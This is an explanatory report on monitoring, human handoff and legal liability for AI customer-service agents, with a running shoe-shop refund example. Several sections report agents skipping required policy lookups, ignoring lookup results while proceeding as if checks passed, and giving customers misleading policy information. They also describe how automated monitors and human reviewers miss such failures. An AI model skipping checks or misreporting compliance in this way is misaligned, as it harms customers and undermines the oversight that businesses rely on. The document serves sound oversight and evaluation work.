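A monitor may also find few breaches because the agent rarely gets far enough to commit one. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* that faults in how a new system's parts fit together can hide the errors that monitors look for. If the shop's order lookup fails half the time, many customers never reach the refund step. Breaches could rise once the lookup is repaired, so the shop should check its tools' error rates before trusting a low breach count.

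### What a correct outcome can hide

Suppose a customer writes that her shoes arrived damaged 12 days ago, and the agent refunds $120 without looking up the delivery date. She is telling the truth, so the refund is due and the shop's records are correct. But by skipping the same check, the agent could wrongly refund the next customer, who says "12 days" about a pair that arrived 45 days ago.

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call the first case a near miss: the agent skipped a required check and got the right result anyway. They looked for such cases with ToolGuard, IBM's system for turning a written policy into code. Instead of blocking tool calls, they used its code to examine finished conversations:

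1. Find each write call in the trace, such as a cancelled booking.
2. Run the policy check for that call and note which facts the check has to look up, such as the booking date.
3. Search the earlier tool calls for the same lookup, or for another that would have supplied the same fact. What the customer said doesn't count.
4. If there is no such lookup and the final result was correct, record a near miss.

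Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times. Near misses occurred in 8–17% of runs with a write call. GPT-5-chat broke the policy outright least often, in 12% of all its runs, but had the highest rate of near misses. A business that chose this model for its low violation rate could be relying partly on customers to tell the truth.

Agents most often skipped checking whether a new flight was available. In other cases, they assumed the card on the original booking was still valid. The researchers added the tool for checking availability to the benchmark themselves, so their total depends partly on how they extended the test.

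The *PolicyGuide* paper applies a similar measure to write calls in successful runs. Without a guard, 25% of the calls on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks lacked a required lookup. With PolicyGuard, the supervisor that raised the agents' success on airline tasks, the figures were 33% and 47%. With PolicyGuide, which follows the procedure from the start, they were 16% and 35%. Small differences mean little because the set of successful runs differed in each case and a model generated the list of required lookups.

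*MANTRA* also found that agents mainly fail by leaving out a required call and rarely make calls in the wrong order. The shoe shop can search for missing calls with ordinary code. Meta's traces contain the input of each tool call, so a program can check every refund for an earlier lookup with the same order number.

That program would still miss an agent that looked up the order and ignored the result. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of how well agents follow long policy documents, found that some agents skipped a check and carried on as if it had passed, while others ran the check and disregarded the result. The program should also read the delivery date in the lookup's output and recalculate whether the refund was due. If the shop has put the lookup and the 30-day limit in a code gate, as described earlier, the agent can't skip them.

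### How well do automated reviews agree with people?

To test their method, Rabinovich and colleagues had one of the researchers read the traces of about 400 runs, half by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 and half by one based on Kimi K2.5. The reader found near misses in 7% of the runs. The researchers compared these findings with those of four automated detectors. Two were programs, each written by a different model to search the traces, and the other two were the same models searching the traces directly.

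| Detector | Share of flags that were real | Share of near misses found |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 35–41% | 100% |
| Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex reading the trace | 100% | 71–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reading the trace | 74–78% | 78–100% |

The ranges cover the two agents. On the same task and traces, the best detector matched the human reader perfectly, while another raised more false alarms than correct ones. A business can't assume that a monitor works just because a similar one did well.

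The perfect score also comes from only about 14 near misses for each agent, and the researchers chose the winning detector using the same runs. A second human reader might have disagreed with the first in some cases. The task was fairly easy to judge, since a trace either contains the required lookup or doesn't. Tone and helpfulness are more subjective, and an AI judge can rate them much higher than people do. The shop should therefore have its own staff label a few hundred conversations and measure the monitor's agreement with them separately for each criterion.

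### False alarms in a million conversations

Even a monitor that agrees well with people can produce mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. In an invented example, a large retailer has 1,000,000 conversations a month, and 0.2% of them break its policy. Its monitor catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations.

| | Breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |
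| Not flagged | 200 | 988,020 | 988,220 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 15% of the flags identify a real problem. If staff took three minutes to check each flag, they would spend 589 hours a month, mostly on conversations with nothing wrong. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies responsible AI, warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who use it or miss critical failures. It adds that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

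The number of flags is also a poor measure of the number of breaches. The monitor flags 1.2% of conversations, six times the real breach rate. If breaches doubled to 4,000, flags would rise by only 15%, to 13,560, which a manager might put down to a busy month. The retailer would get a better estimate by having people check a random sample of flags each month and count how many are real breaches.

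The retailer can also run the monitor only on conversations where a breach would cost the most. Suppose 50,000 of the conversations include a refund, and 1,500 of the 2,000 breaches occur in those. A monitor with the same accuracy would raise 1,835 flags, of which 1,350 (74%) would be real breaches. It would miss breaches elsewhere, such as an address disclosed to a stranger, so the retailer would need a separate check for them.

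The 200 breaches that the monitor misses are harder to find. They make up about one in 4,900 of the unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. The retailer can instead mix test conversations containing known breaches with the real ones and count how many of the test conversations the monitor flags. This will overestimate the share of breaches the monitor catches if the invented breaches are more obvious than the real ones, so the retailer should also include real breaches found in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint or a mismatch in the payment records.

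## When does a person step in, and can people keep up?

A customer writes to the shoe shop that a pair of $240 boots arrived with a torn seam. The shop's policy requires a member of staff to be involved in any refund above $200. That person could take over the whole conversation, or the agent could carry on and ask them only to approve the refund. A reviewer might read the conversation a week later. If the reviewer finds that the agent has been paying late claims for days, a manager might switch the agent off.

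| What the person does | What triggers it | Who acts | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over the conversation | The customer asks for a person, the agent is unsure, or a rule requires it | A member of the service staff | A handoff message, then replies from a person |
| Approves one action | A write call above a limit, such as a large refund | Someone with approval rights in the payment system | The agent stays in the chat and explains that the refund is waiting for approval |
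| Reviews conversations afterwards | A monitor's flag or a random sample | A quality reviewer | Nothing, unless the shop gets in touch to correct a mistake |
| Stops the agent | A run of errors, an attack or a faulty update | A manager with access to the settings | No more replies from the agent |

A person can prevent a bad refund by taking over from the agent or by deciding whether to approve the refund before it is issued. Reviewing the refund later can only reveal the mistake, and stopping the agent prevents further ones.

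### How a handoff works on Meta's platform

While Meta's agent is on, it answers every new conversation on the shop's number. The shop's own software stays on standby, which means it receives copies of the customer's messages and the agent's replies but doesn't respond. For the $240 boots, a handoff would go like this:

1. The agent hands off because of the $200 rule in its skill, provided that the model follows it. An "integrity violation", a term that 360dialog doesn't explain, also triggers a handoff, as do uncertainty and a request for a person.
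2. The customer gets a handoff message. The shop's handoff setting affects only the wording. If the shop hasn't set its own message, the customer gets a translated default, which may suit a shop with customers in several languages better.
3. Meta notifies the shop's software that control has passed. According to 360dialog's *Webhooks*, this notice can include up to 2,000 characters of notes and, when available, an AI-written summary of the conversation.
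4. The agent goes silent in that chat, and a member of staff replies.
5. When the problem is settled, the shop's software can pass the conversation back to the agent. It can also release it, which leaves the conversation idle without returning it to the agent straight away.

Resellers found problems at several of these steps. Jelou warns that if a business hasn't subscribed to the standby feed, the handoff still happens but the operator gets no history. The customer has to describe the torn seam again. In November, 360dialog was not yet forwarding the notice in step 3 to its customers. That notice contains the summary, so a shop connected through 360dialog presumably didn't get the summary either.

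The shop's software also has no way to check with Meta who currently controls a conversation, so it has to infer this from the feed on which each message arrives. If it infers wrongly, staff may assume the agent is answering while the customer waits for a person.

When an employee hands a conversation back to the agent, the agent no longer has the earlier context. For example, if the employee promised the customer a $20 voucher and the customer asks about it, the agent may deny that the shop offers any. Staff should record promises and refunds in the order system, where the agent can look them up.

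Staff may also want to step in without being asked, for example when they notice the agent misreading an order. On Meta's platform, they do this by sending a message. An employee can't silence the agent just to read the chat first, unless the shop's software is the number's designated "escalation partner", according to Zernio's *Change who answers a conversation (handover) API Reference*. Sending a quick "one moment, I'm looking into this" solves the problem. Through Jelou, operators can join on their own initiative only while the agent is restricted to its allowlist, so they lose this option when the agent opens to every customer.

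These details change quickly. Zernio found on 8 September 2026 that Meta rejected the command for passing a conversation straight to the agent, but 360dialog recommended that command in November. A shop should retest the handoff, including the return to the agent, after each platform update.

Kapso, which sells tools for automating WhatsApp conversations, makes it clearer who is responsible for each one. Its *WhatsApp human handoff for AI agents and workflows* describes a handoff that stops the automation, marks the conversation as waiting for a person, assigns it to an employee or team, and gives staff the conversation history. A manager could therefore see how many customers are waiting and for whom. On Meta's platform, the business needs other software to keep that list. The list only helps if staff work through it, though, and Kapso doesn't report how long its clients' customers wait.

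### When should the agent hand off?

The simplest trigger for a handoff is a customer asking for a person. Some people ask out of habit before describing the problem, so the agent might offer to help once and hand off if the customer asks again. Offering more than once would keep customers from staff who may be the only ones able to help.

Topics are harder to define. Rework, a software company, suggests sending customers to staff when they use words such as "refund", "complaint" or "legal". That rule would send staff a customer who only wants to know how long a refund takes, but miss one who wrote "my shoes arrived damaged, I want my money back". A model can sort messages by meaning, but less predictably than a keyword rule.

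Code can enforce an amount limit exactly once the agent has looked up the order. It can also count the agent's clarifying questions. In Rework's example, the agent hands the conversation to a person after more than two such questions, which would at least limit how often a customer is asked for the same order number.

Rework also suggests handing off when the agent's confidence falls below 70%. That threshold is of little use until the business has compared the agent's confidence scores with its actual errors. An agent that has retrieved last year's policy, for example, may give the old 60-day limit with high confidence. A sample skill in 360dialog's configuration guide for Meta's agent tells the agent to hand off if the answer isn't in the information supplied. 360dialog's guides don't describe a confidence threshold that a business can adjust.

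A customer's anger is a good reason to offer them a person to talk to, since an apology from software may make things worse. But if staff then grant refunds that the agent correctly refused, customers will learn that they can get a refund by shouting. The 30-day limit should apply to staff as well as the agent, and staff should record any exceptions they make.

Triggers that are too sensitive are expensive. The retailer in the earlier example has a million conversations a month. If it hands off 20% of them and each takes staff ten minutes, the handoffs take about 33,000 staff hours a month, or roughly 220 full-time employees. Each extra percentage point adds about 11 employees.

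A 20% handoff rate is realistic for at least one company. Rolf Njor Jensen, chief technology officer of the online bank Lunar, says that 80% of customer sessions end without escalation to a person (Andersen, 2026, *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*). In the bank's own surveys, 70% of those sessions get the top satisfaction score, which Jensen says is a higher share than when people handled every session. The comparison favours the AI, because the sessions it finishes alone are probably the easier ones. The figures also don't show whether Lunar hands off the right sessions.

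If handoff triggers aren't sensitive enough, customers get stuck with an agent that can't help, or the agent takes actions it should have left to staff. But extra handoffs help only if staff answer them.

WhatsApp's rules also limit how long staff have to reply. *WhatsApp Handoff Support*, which describes the delight.ai platform, notes that WhatsApp's 24-hour messaging window still applies after a handoff. Once 24 hours have passed since the customer's last message, a business can send only WhatsApp-approved message templates. If the shop's agent hands off a chat on Friday night and nobody opens it until Monday, the employee has to send a template instead of typing an answer.

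### A refund of $20 and a refund of $2,000

Suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and the business loses the full amount of each wrong refund. An approval takes an employee three minutes, at $30 an hour. Taking over the conversation costs $10, the low end of Sacra's estimate for a case that staff handle.

| | $20 refund | $2,000 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per refund if nobody checks | $0.20 | $20 |
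| Cost of an approval | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Cost of a takeover | $10 | $10 |

A check pays for itself when

amount × error rate × share of errors the employee catches > cost of the check

If employees catch every error, approval is worthwhile above $150 and a takeover above $1,000. If they catch only half, these amounts double to $300 and $2,000. The shop's $200 limit is reasonable for approvals but rather low for takeovers, unless the agent makes more mistakes or large claims attract more fraud.

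The shop should let the agent pay the $20 refund if it keeps the customer's total within the limit, and check a sample of these refunds later. The $2,000 refund, perhaps for a football team's boots, needs a person's approval at least. If the damage is in dispute, a person should take over, because the agent can't inspect the boots and the customer has a lot to lose from a wrong refusal.

An approval step only helps if the employee has the facts. An employee who sees only a button reading "Approve $2,000?" can't tell that the agent has the wrong order or that the customer never confirmed. The request should show the order record, the delivery date, the customer's photo and confirmation, and any earlier refunds. The employee also needs a "hold and take over" option, because otherwise the only way to resolve a doubt is to refuse the refund.

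Requiring approval for every refund may make the process less safe. An employee who approves 200 small refunds a day may approve a $2,000 one just as automatically.

### Reviewing 11,780 flags

Checking the retailer's 11,780 monthly flags at three minutes each would take 589 hours, enough work for about four full-time reviewers. That is far fewer than the 220 people handling handoffs, but reviewers don't answer customers, so a manager short of staff may be tempted to cut reviewing first.

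The retailer could check only some of the flags. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every real breach and uses the earlier figures for refund conversations, which account for 1,835 of the flags.

| What reviewers check | Hours a month | Real breaches found |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,780 flags | 589 | 1,800 |
| A random 1,000 flags | 50 | about 153 |
| All 1,835 flags on refund conversations | 92 | 1,350 |
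| All refund flags and a random 500 of the rest | 117 | about 1,373 |

In a typical month, reviewing the random sample of 1,000 flags could let the retailer estimate that between about 1,550 and 2,050 of all the flags are real breaches. But more than 1,600 real breaches would go uncorrected, and the customers affected might never hear from the retailer.

Checking all the refund flags finds three quarters of the flagged breaches in less than a sixth of the time. But it would miss an agent that gives a customer's address to anyone who quotes an order number. Checking the extra 500 flags should reveal such a problem if it is common, but probably not if it affects only ten customers. Reviewers also need to check some unflagged conversations, because the flags don't include the 200 breaches that the monitor missed.

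### Do reviewers notice rare errors?

The table's assumption is generous, because people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking too soon. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

Reading a conversation is a different task from searching an image, so the percentages may not apply here. But if reviewers missed 30% of real breaches, the team checking every flag would find 1,260 instead of 1,800. Real breaches make up a much larger share of refund flags than of other flags, so checking refund flags first may help reviewers stay alert as well as save time. Reviewers are most likely to lose concentration on unflagged conversations, where breaches are rarest.

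Reviewers can also miss an error that the chat doesn't show, so the retailer should put the tool calls and order record beside the transcript.

There is little evidence from real customer service. A complaint about Intercom by bosbeest describes a wrong answer that staff corrected, which shows that people sometimes catch errors, but not how many they miss.

The retailer can test its own reviewers by mixing in conversations with known breaches, as airport security does when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags. If it mixes in 50 a month and reviewers catch 35, they are probably missing a substantial share of real breaches too. The test conversations also give reviewers something to find. They should be as varied as the real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

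### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known case of a business that relied heavily on AI for customer service and then hired people again. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time employees (Fortune, 2024). According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Customers were about as satisfied as with human staff, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and requests were typically settled in under two minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

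By those figures, people still handled about 1.15 million chats a month. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Klarna reported savings of $39 million for 2024, close to the forecast. The Information called that amount "pitifully small" for a company that had talked so much about AI.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had led to "lower quality". He wanted customers to know "there will be always a human if you want", according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. Klarna started hiring service staff again, which Finextra described as an acknowledgement that people often still want to talk to a human.

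Many headlines treated this as a failure of AI. Siemiatkowski replied that the company was giving its assistant more work, as OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reported. Klarna's later figures support his claim. By the third quarter of 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million. But Forrester analyst Kate Leggett told the trade publication Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI.

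By February 2026 Klarna was recruiting its own customers to work part-time in customer service (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*). The assistant answers the easy questions, and Siemiatkowski wants human help to become a "VIP experience". He says satisfaction with the new recruits is "through the roof" (Customer Experience Dive). He also expects Klarna's total headcount to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, so the company has brought people back while still pursuing automation. On 17 November it gave a small group of users a new assistant that can also help with returns and bookings (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*).

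The Klarna case is mainly about whether customers can reach a person, though it is often cited as proof that AI agents need human oversight. Klarna hired people to talk to customers, not to check the assistant's work, and its published figures don't cover wrong refunds or how many of them staff caught. Readers also can't use the figures to separate the assistant's weaknesses from the effects of having too few people for the remaining third of the chats.

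Klarna's experience shows that an assistant can have good average scores and still have a problem serious enough to change a company's plans. Its assistant matched human staff on satisfaction in 2024, but a year later the chief executive was talking about lower quality. Many of the assistant's chats were simple questions such as "did I pay Klarna?", which need only a read call. A high average on those is little evidence of how it handled a disputed payment.

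### Stopping the agent

When the shoe shop switches off Meta's agent, it stops responding in every conversation, including those in progress. After the shop turns it back on, the agent answers only new conversations, according to 360dialog. So even after a five-minute stop, staff have to take over every open chat, and those customers get no reply until someone does.

The chain of 40 shops would have to do this for every number. Meta sends no notice when an agent goes on or off, so the chain's program should read each setting afterwards. An agent can also stop without anybody deciding it should, for example when Meta suspends access because a business has reached the limit of its credit line.

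Switching off the agent doesn't undo the refunds it has already made, and it may not stop the ones under way. If a refund is awaiting approval in Stripe and an employee approves it after the shutdown, Stripe will still send the money. The shop has to cancel pending requests separately.

Switching an agent off completely may be impractical for a large business. If the retailer's agent normally finishes 800,000 conversations a month without staff, switching it off would leave staff with about 27,000 more chats a day. A manager who knows that nobody can answer those chats will hesitate to switch it off, and the agent will keep making mistakes in the meantime.

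Withdrawing only the refund tool is easier, because the agent can still answer questions about deliveries while staff handle refunds. Refunds come to about 1,700 conversations a day. At ten minutes each, they would occupy about 40 people, which is still a lot to find at short notice. The retailer could instead lower the agent's refund limit to $20 until it has found the fault.

The retailer should decide in advance who may withdraw the agent's refund tool overnight and what should trigger this, such as refunds running at three times the usual hourly rate. Code can then withdraw the tool automatically and alert a manager, who decides when to restore it.

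## Who is responsible when the agent gets it wrong?

Withdrawing the refund tool prevents further mistakes, but someone still has to pay for the ones the agent has already made. A customer who loses money will usually claim against the business, because that is who they dealt with. The business may then try to recover its loss from the platform, and the platform from the model developer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

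Lawyers usually start from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which allowed no claims after travel. Moffatt booked, applied for the reduced fare six days later and didn't get it, although an employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

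Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission".

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. Rivers found all of them:

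- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
- The chatbot's statement was misleading.
- The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Customers don't have to check one part of a website against another.
- Moffatt had lost money as a result, since the full fares cost $650.88 more than the reduced ones would have.

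With interest and fees, the airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

The decision doesn't bind any court. The law scholar Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The Canadian Bar Association's magazine predicted in *Proving AI's misrepresentation* that the rules on AI and corporate liability "probably won't be written in small claims court". Still, lawyers far from Canada use the decision because they have nothing better. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026), which covers South African law, opens with Moffatt's case.

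The tribunal also said little about AI as such. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it ran, so the reasoning would apply equally to a scripted one. Sookman (2024) treats the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

Because the claim was for negligence, a business that could show it had taken reasonable care might have won. The shoe shop could argue this if it could show that it had tested its agent on the refund rule after every change and corrected errors within a day. Air Canada offered no such evidence. But this defence wouldn't help if the agent's promise had become part of a contract, because a business has to keep its contracts however careful it was.

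### From wrong words to wrong actions

A German court has since gone further than the tribunal. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI-written summaries, shown above its search results, that had falsely linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Google argued users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. But Google had both built the AI and offered it to the public, so the ruling doesn't settle who pays when a shop uses another company's agent.

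Both rulings concern what a system wrote. The closest well-known case about a system's actions comes from finance. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a trading program owned by another firm, B2C2, sell at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that this broke its contract with B2C2. Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had mistakenly believed they would trade at close to market prices. That mistake could have undone the trades only if B2C2 had known about it. Because a program can't have knowledge, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known when writing it. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but it would be harder to apply to a language model, whose developer can't foresee what it will agree to with a particular customer.

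In the shoe shop, different mistakes would lead to different claims:

- **The agent refunds $1,200 for a $120 pair.** The customer can hardly fail to notice. In most countries the shop can demand the extra $1,080 back, but it has to find the error first and may not think a lawsuit worthwhile.
- **The agent refuses a refund that is due.** The shop still owes the money. The customer doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.
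- **The agent offers a 40% discount that the shop never approved.** If the customer accepts in good faith, the shop may have to honour it.
- **The agent sends a stranger the customer's address.** The customer may have a claim under data protection law, and the shop can't take the address back.

### What the contracts do

The customer isn't a party to the contract between the shop and the platform, so it can't take away the customer's claim against the shop. The contract determines only whether the platform has to reimburse the shop for any of what the shop pays the customer.

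The shop would first have to show that the platform broke a promise, which is difficult if the platform's software did what it was set up to do. If the model generated a refund request on day 45 and the connector carried it out, the connector worked. Software suppliers seldom promise that a model's output will be correct.

Even if the shop succeeds, the contract probably limits what it can recover. Salesforce's standard agreement has long capped each side's total liability at roughly what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the shoe shop had a similar cap and spent $450 a month on messages, the cap would be $5,400. Five refunds of $1,200 instead of $120 would use that up. Such contracts also tend to exclude indirect losses, such as the sales a shop loses when an embarrassing conversation spreads online.

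Platforms' terms also impose duties on the business. Salesforce's 2023 AI acceptable use policy barred customers from using its AI for automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a person made the final decision. A business that let the agent make such decisions alone would have broken its contract with Salesforce before any dispute began. A small shop has to accept such terms, including Meta's AI terms, or go without the agent, but a large insurer may be able to negotiate.

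Some suppliers share the cost of failure through their prices. Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). But the supplier waives only its fee. If an AI agent wrongly pays out $120 and a person then finishes the conversation, the supplier gives up about a dollar and the shop bears the $120 loss.

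The shop therefore carries most of the risk for a system it can only partly inspect. It can rewrite its policy, read the conversations and tool calls, and remove a connector. It can't examine the model or how the developer trained it, and it may not be able to stop the platform from replacing the model with a newer version. Before signing, it should ask for notice of model changes, access to complete records and a higher liability cap for faults in the platform's own code.

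### Telling customers that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Suppliers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to generated content, but this grace period never covered the duty to tell people, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Act's rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, after a delay described in Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Those rules cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that handles shoe refunds would normally fall outside them.

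The duty to tell people falls on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A shop that switches on a platform's ready-made agent is normally a "deployer", and the platform has to build in the notice. But a business can itself be the provider if it has an agent developed and runs it under its own brand, or if it modifies an existing system, for example with new training data, and offers it under its own name. Uploading a returns policy probably doesn't count as such a change. A business that builds a heavily customised agent on a developer platform and gives it a name of its own should take legal advice on which role it has.

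The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what a notice telling people they are dealing with an AI should look like. They aren't binding, but authorities will probably follow them. Customer helpdesks can't skip the notice on the grounds that everyone recognises a chatbot. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a vague label such as "assistant". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings such as complaints handling. An agent that acts for someone should also disclose whom it acts for.

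Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office is responsible when one company supplies both the system and the model inside it. The AI Office would therefore probably oversee Meta's agent, while a national authority would probably oversee an agent from a specialist that uses other developers' models.

### Decisions without a person

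Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A business may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the business relies on the contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

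Refusing a $120 refund may not be significant enough, but cancelling an insurance policy almost certainly is. The shop can avoid the argument by letting any customer whose claim the agent refuses ask for a review by an employee who has the authority to change the outcome.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a person is involved. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on the score. If an employee approves whatever the agent proposes, 200 times a day, those decisions may likewise count as automated.

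### Consumer law

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may make it compensate customers. The guidance isn't legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the laws behind it are.

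In one of the CMA's examples, an agent that handles refunds has to take account of customers' statutory rights as well as the shop's own terms. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review its conversations. If the agent keeps getting a time limit wrong, the business should correct the prompt or workflow quickly.

This is a problem for the guardrails described so far, which are all meant to keep an agent within the shop's policy. In the UK, a customer whose shoes turn out to be faulty can normally reject them for a full refund within 30 days. After that, the customer can still be entitled to a repair or a replacement. An agent that tells someone on day 45 that "the period has ended" and closes the ticket has followed the shop's rule but may have misled the customer about the law. A code gate would make the agent give the same answer every time. Somebody who knows the law in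 each country where the shop sells needs to read the policy before anyone turns it into code.

The CMA also wants a person "actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions, but it doesn't specify how many conversations to check. A retailer with a million conversations a month can't read them all, so it will need to show why its sample was sensible and what it did about the errors it found.

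### California

California bars anyone from using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI have also been unable to argue that it caused the harm autonomously (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*). This rules out the argument that Rivers read into Air Canada's defence. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. They can also introduce evidence that others were at fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

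Another law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), it bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer-service chatbot as human. During business hours, they must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer who asks for a person within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. After that, they must try not to keep the customer waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total.

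The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. If a prosecutor treated 100 stranded customers as 100 violations, the maximum would be $995,000. But customers can't sue under this law, and a business meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply.

The shoe shop is far too small for this law to apply, but a large retailer will need to record when each customer asked for a person and when one replied. This is awkward on Meta's platform because the business's software has to determine on its own who controls a conversation. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handoff into their products.

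### Reconstructing a disputed refund

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada lost partly because it didn't produce its own records. It referred to its contract terms without providing them, so Rivers rejected that defence. The airline also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so he assumed that such evidence wouldn't have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure.

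Suppose the shoe shop cuts its refund limit from 60 days back to 30 on 2 January. The next day, the agent tells a customer that she has 60 days. She returns the shoes on day 50, the shop refuses the refund, and she produces a screenshot. The shop would need these records:

| Record | What it would show | Where the shop can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Which limit was in force on 3 January, and whether an old FAQ still gave 60 days | Its own files, since 360dialog lists no version history for Meta's platform |
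| Conversation | What the customer asked and what the agent promised | The platform |
| Tool calls | Whether the agent looked up the order, and what came back | Traces on Meta's platform; session records on Salesforce's |
| Checks | Whether a code rule or supervisor ran, and its verdict | The platform's logs, including Salesforce's optional audit trail |
| Approvals | Who approved or refused the refund, and on what information | The payment service or helpdesk |
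| Model version | Whether the model had changed since the last test | The platform, if it tells the business |

The shop will probably have to honour the promise whatever the records show, but the records can help decide who should bear the cost. If an old FAQ still gave the 60-day limit, the mistake was the shop's. If Meta's automated review had blocked the new refund skill, the shop could complain that the platform had accepted the text without applying it, although the shop should have checked the skill's status. If all the settings were correct and the model didn't follow them, the shop could neither see nor fix the failure, and the platform most likely broke no promise to the shop.

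The records also need to share details, such as the order number and the exact time. Otherwise an employee may have to guess which of several similar tool calls belonged to the disputed chat.

How long the shop should keep these records depends on how late a customer can sue. Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot took place 15 months before the tribunal's decision, and customers in England generally have six years to bring a contract claim. If the platform deleted conversations after 90 days, the shop would have only the customer's screenshot. The shop should therefore export its records regularly rather than rely on the supplier's retention period. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. One compromise is to keep the refund record and policy version for as long as a customer can sue, and delete routine chats, such as those about opening hours, after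 a few months.

### Should the platform share the responsibility?

One reason to hold the business responsible is that the customer knows which shop sold the shoes but not which companies supplied the agent and the model. If the shop could send her to the platform, and the platform to the developer, she would probably give up on the $120. The shop also chose to connect the agent to the payment system, and it keeps the savings when the agent works. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it. As Heaton summarises their view, a company would be liable for mistakes by human writers and shouldn't escape liability by using faulty AI.

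The argument for sharing responsibility is that a platform can prevent some mistakes that the businesses using it can't. A fault in the platform's code can affect thousands of businesses at once, and only the platform can fix it. Meta blamed the Instagram account takeovers on a bug in its own code, and a shop relying on similar code would have had no way to find it. A platform can also spot an attack on many businesses that looks like a single odd conversation to each of them. If the businesses bear all the losses, the platform has less reason to pay for better checks.

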